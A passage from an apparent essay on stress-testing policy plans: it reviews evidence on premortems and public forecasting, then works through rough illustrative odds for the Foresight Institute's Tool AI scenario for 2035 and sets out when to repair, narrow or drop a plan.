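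In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem with 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The students were split among five conditions, with about 36 in each. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons, which is roughly what a devil's advocate does. When the students then thought of solutions to the problems they had found, their confidence rose again, and it rose most among those who had done the premortem.

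Neither change shows that anyone's judgement improved. Imagining a failure may make it seem more likely whatever the plan's merits, just as imagining a victory made it seem more likely to Carroll's students. Suppose a premortem lowers confidence from 80 to 60 percent in sound and flawed plans alike. That would help a group that is always overconfident, but it wouldn't help the group choose between two plans. To test whether a premortem improves judgement, researchers would have to give some people a sound plan and others a version with a serious hidden flaw, and see whether confidence falls more in the flawed one. The later rise in confidence is even harder to interpret, because the students may have fixed the plan or may have felt better because they had worked on it.

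There is a little evidence on whether premortems improve plans. In *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis by M. Peabody, teams drawn from 52 Army cadets did six field exercises with little time to plan, using a premortem for half of the exercises and the standard military method for the rest. *Premortem light* describes a trial with a similar design, and possibly the same teams. With a quick version of the premortem, teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one idea and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. These results are more useful than a change in confidence, because the teams carried out their plans and the researchers could see what went wrong. But the cadets found out within minutes whether a plan worked, and they didn't have to predict what a foreign government would do in seven years.

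People who use premortems at work tend to like them. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and credited the method with greatly improving how project teams identify risks. The reviewers already considered it a best practice, so their review shows little more than that experienced managers find a premortem worth spending an afternoon on.

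Premortems carry extra risks in government. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, warn that the results may leak to the press or to Congress and reduce support for a strategy. Some participants might also use the exercise to weaken the plan, or to delay it while they try to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum have therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This probably makes people more candid, but nobody can check later whether the group foresaw a problem that occurred or whether anyone acted on the warning. A leak would do much less harm to a think tank that publishes a pathway, so it could publish the list of problems its premortem identified.

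### Forecasting the milestones

An author can also ask strangers to estimate the plan's odds of success. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published two scenarios for AI in 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviews and several rounds of feedback, with 13 named contributors to each. In the Tool AI scenario, people build powerful systems that assist them but have limited ability to act alone. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration) scenario, many separate groups develop AI and other technologies, emphasising defence and keeping power spread out. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers the scenarios as starting points for stress-testing, "not predictions or endorsements".

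The Foresight Institute worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to turn key milestones from both scenarios into public questions. This is a good idea because it separates imagining a future from estimating how likely it is. But the institute offered its $5,000 prize to the eight people who wrote the best comments, which rewarded explanations rather than accuracy. According to *AI Pathways*, the contest ended in November 2025 and the questions stay open until 2030. The last five years of both scenarios are therefore untested.

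Reader comments can be valuable. In a comment on the institute's launch post, one reader went through the d/acc scenario item by item and pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' electricity, that farms under artificial light waste a lot of energy, and that most scientists would rather specialise than divide their time between four kinds of career. The scenario could probably still work with all of these corrections, but the authors got them without any effort.

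Public forecasts have some common weaknesses:

- Few people may answer. In a mid-2026 list of AI questions on Metaculus, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, but only nine had forecast whether the two largest AI companies' revenue would pass $1 trillion a year in 2030, and three whether a government would nationalise certain AI companies. In an earlier workshop, which Metaculus' *AI risk and policy forecasts* describes, about 20 people took part and only five or six answered each question.
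- Good forecasters may not be good at this. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Most have earned their reputations on events only months away.
- The question may not match the step. The crowd's answer to Metaculus' *How many of these countries will restrict high-risk AI deployment before 2030* was 7.72. This sounds encouraging for Tool AI, but a country could restrict AI in hiring and still allow fully autonomous agents.
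- The platform may not be independent. Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the Tool AI scenario, is a co-founder of Metaculus, and Deger Turan, who runs it, contributed to the d/acc scenario. They don't control the odds, but whoever chooses the questions decides what the crowd gets to doubt.

Authors should choose questions whose answers would change their minds. Suppose a milestone has a 40 percent chance of happening, and the plan has a 20 percent chance of success if it does and 5 percent if it doesn't. The plan's overall chance is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5, or 11 percent, and learning whether the milestone happened will move it to 20 or 5. If the plan's chance were 11 percent either way, the question wouldn't help authors judge the plan, however many people answered it. It's also worth asking forecasters for the two conditional estimates, to see whether outsiders agree that the milestone matters.

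### A short review of the Tool AI scenario

The review below applies the checks in order to the central idea of the Tool AI scenario and to the policies Aguirre recommends for reaching it. All the odds are rough guesses for illustration.

The goal is that by 2035, people get many of the benefits they hope for from AGI by using advanced tools that they control, and nobody has built AGI. The scenario is meant to be plausible under certain conditions, which it stipulates. Aguirre goes further and recommends the policies, arguing in Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements* for holding developers liable, limiting access, setting guardrails from outside the companies and cooperating internationally. He is the institute's chief executive, and its *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists the Foresight scenarios within one of the institute's own projects,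 so the scenario's sponsor has a policy to promote.

The pathway depends on four steps. Regulators have to be able to tell a permitted tool from a forbidden system. The United States and China have to adopt limits before anyone builds a forbidden system. The limits have to hold until 2035. The permitted tools have to be good enough that people get most of the benefits.

Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* judges whether an AI system counts as a tool by how autonomous, general and intelligent it is. Systems with one of these properties are mostly acceptable, systems with two need a lot of care, and a system that is strong in all three should not exist. This would still permit a very intelligent general adviser that never acts by itself. The essay notes that a tool isn't automatically safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

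The definition is easier to write than to apply, because someone can turn a permitted adviser into an agent within a day by connecting it to software that carries out whatever it suggests. Inspectors would also have to know what a data centre is training, which is harder than counting its chips. A reviewer might give this step a 60 percent chance of success.

*Would rivals agree?* The limits would cost each country less than a full shutdown, because companies could go on selling advanced AI. But each side would fear that the other was secretly building agents, which are useful to armies. Suppose, generously, that there is a 15 percent chance that both countries adopt limits in time.

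Congress has little time to pass the limits. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecasts for the first general AI system ran from March 2029 to June 2041, with a median of February 2033. That implies about a one in four chance that the system arrives before March 2029. If the limits took 18 months to start, like most measures in the SAFE AI Act, Congress would have to pass them by September 2027 for them to take effect by March 2029. The forecasts predate the AI results of autumn 2026, so the deadline may be earlier.

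*Would the limits hold?* Gwern argued years ago that tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more useful, and companies already sell agents widely. If a company would earn 15 units more by selling a forbidden system than a permitted one, and had a 30 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 50 units to make cheating unprofitable, since 0.3 × 50 = 15. A small company may not have that much to lose, so liability alone wouldn't stop it. The cheapest way around the rules is to have an employee click "approve" on everything the AI proposes and call the result a tool. With other safeguards, the limits might have a 50 percent chance of lasting.

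Support for Tool AI is uncertain too. A commenter on Foresight's launch post quoted the scenario's claim that nearly every expert interviewed for it preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. In a survey the commenter had run on the same forum, banning AI agents got only 1 of 39 votes. Neither group represents the public. The results also aren't directly comparable, because the survey implied a permanent ban, while a member of the Foresight team replied that most people saw Tool AI as an interim solution that keeps the option of AGI open.

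That reply matters for the last check because, if Tool AI is an interim stage, somebody still has to make AGI safe before that stage ends. The pathway's miracle step therefore moves to some time after 2035. That is fine as long as the plan includes the safety research and a test for when to end the limits.

The final step looks the strongest, with perhaps a 70 percent chance that tools bring most of the benefits if the limits hold. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 3 percent.

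The world could also reach 2035 without AGI because nobody manages to build it. The Metaculus forecasts imply about a 40 percent chance of this, though that now seems high. An advocate shouldn't count those futures as successes for the policy, since AGI wouldn't have been built even without the limits.

The record of this review fits on a page:

- Goal: most of the benefits of AGI by 2035, from tools under human control and with no AGI
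- Kind of claim: a plausible story under stipulated conditions, with recommended policies
- Odds that the policies achieve it: about 3 percent
- Unanswered: who decides when the limits end, and what AI would have to pass
- Decision: narrow the plan

| Load-bearing step | Odds if earlier steps happen | Opponent and best move | Early sign of failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators can tell tools from forbidden systems | 60% | Companies add a person who approves everything | Trial inspectors disagree about most cases | Ban specific dangerous abilities |
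| The US and China adopt limits in time | 15% | Each government waits for the other | No talks about limits by the end of 2027 | Liability and outside testing at home |
| The limits hold until 2035 | 50% | An army builds agents in secret | Users routinely turn tools into agents | A temporary halt to larger training runs |
| Tools bring most of the benefits | 70% | Companies campaign to sell agents | Tools fall far behind in medical research | Supervised agents in a few fields |

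The reviewer should date the record and give it to the authors before publishing it. They may know of a mechanism that the reviewer missed, and if they dispute the 15 percent, they can give their own number and explain it.

### Repair, narrow or drop

An author should repair a plan when a step fails but somebody can describe another way to do the same job. For example, if inspectors can't agree on what counts as a tool, regulators could test for particular dangerous abilities. The reviewer then has to go through the list again, because the repair may break another step or create a new opponent. A plan that needs several repairs may well fail even if each one is likely to work, because three independent repairs with a 70 percent chance each will all work only 34 percent of the time.

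Narrowing makes sense when a few steps would be worth taking even if the rest never happened. In the Tool AI case, liability and outside testing could do some good in a single country, while the treaty needs two. The ban could also be temporary and apply only to systems strong in all three properties, which would allow most agents people use today.

To see why the narrow plan might be better, suppose that full success is worth 50 points and that a failed attempt loses 2 points because careful countries hold back while careless ones don't. With a 3 percent chance of success, the full plan is worth 0.03 × 50 − 0.97 × 2, or about −0.4 points. If the narrow plan gains only 8 points when it succeeds but has a 25 percent chance of success, and loses 0.4 points when it fails, it is worth 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 0.4, or 1.7 points. If a failed attempt at the full plan lost 1 point instead of 2, the full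 plan would be worth about 0.5 points, so its defenders should concentrate on making failure less harmful.

An author should drop a plan when a step it depends on has no known mechanism and no fallback, and a half-finished attempt would leave people worse off than the best alternative would. Low odds alone don't justify dropping a plan, since every plan for the same problem may have low odds. Dropping a plan is hard after a year of work, so authors should write down the conditions for dropping it before they start and ask someone else to decide whether those conditions have been met.
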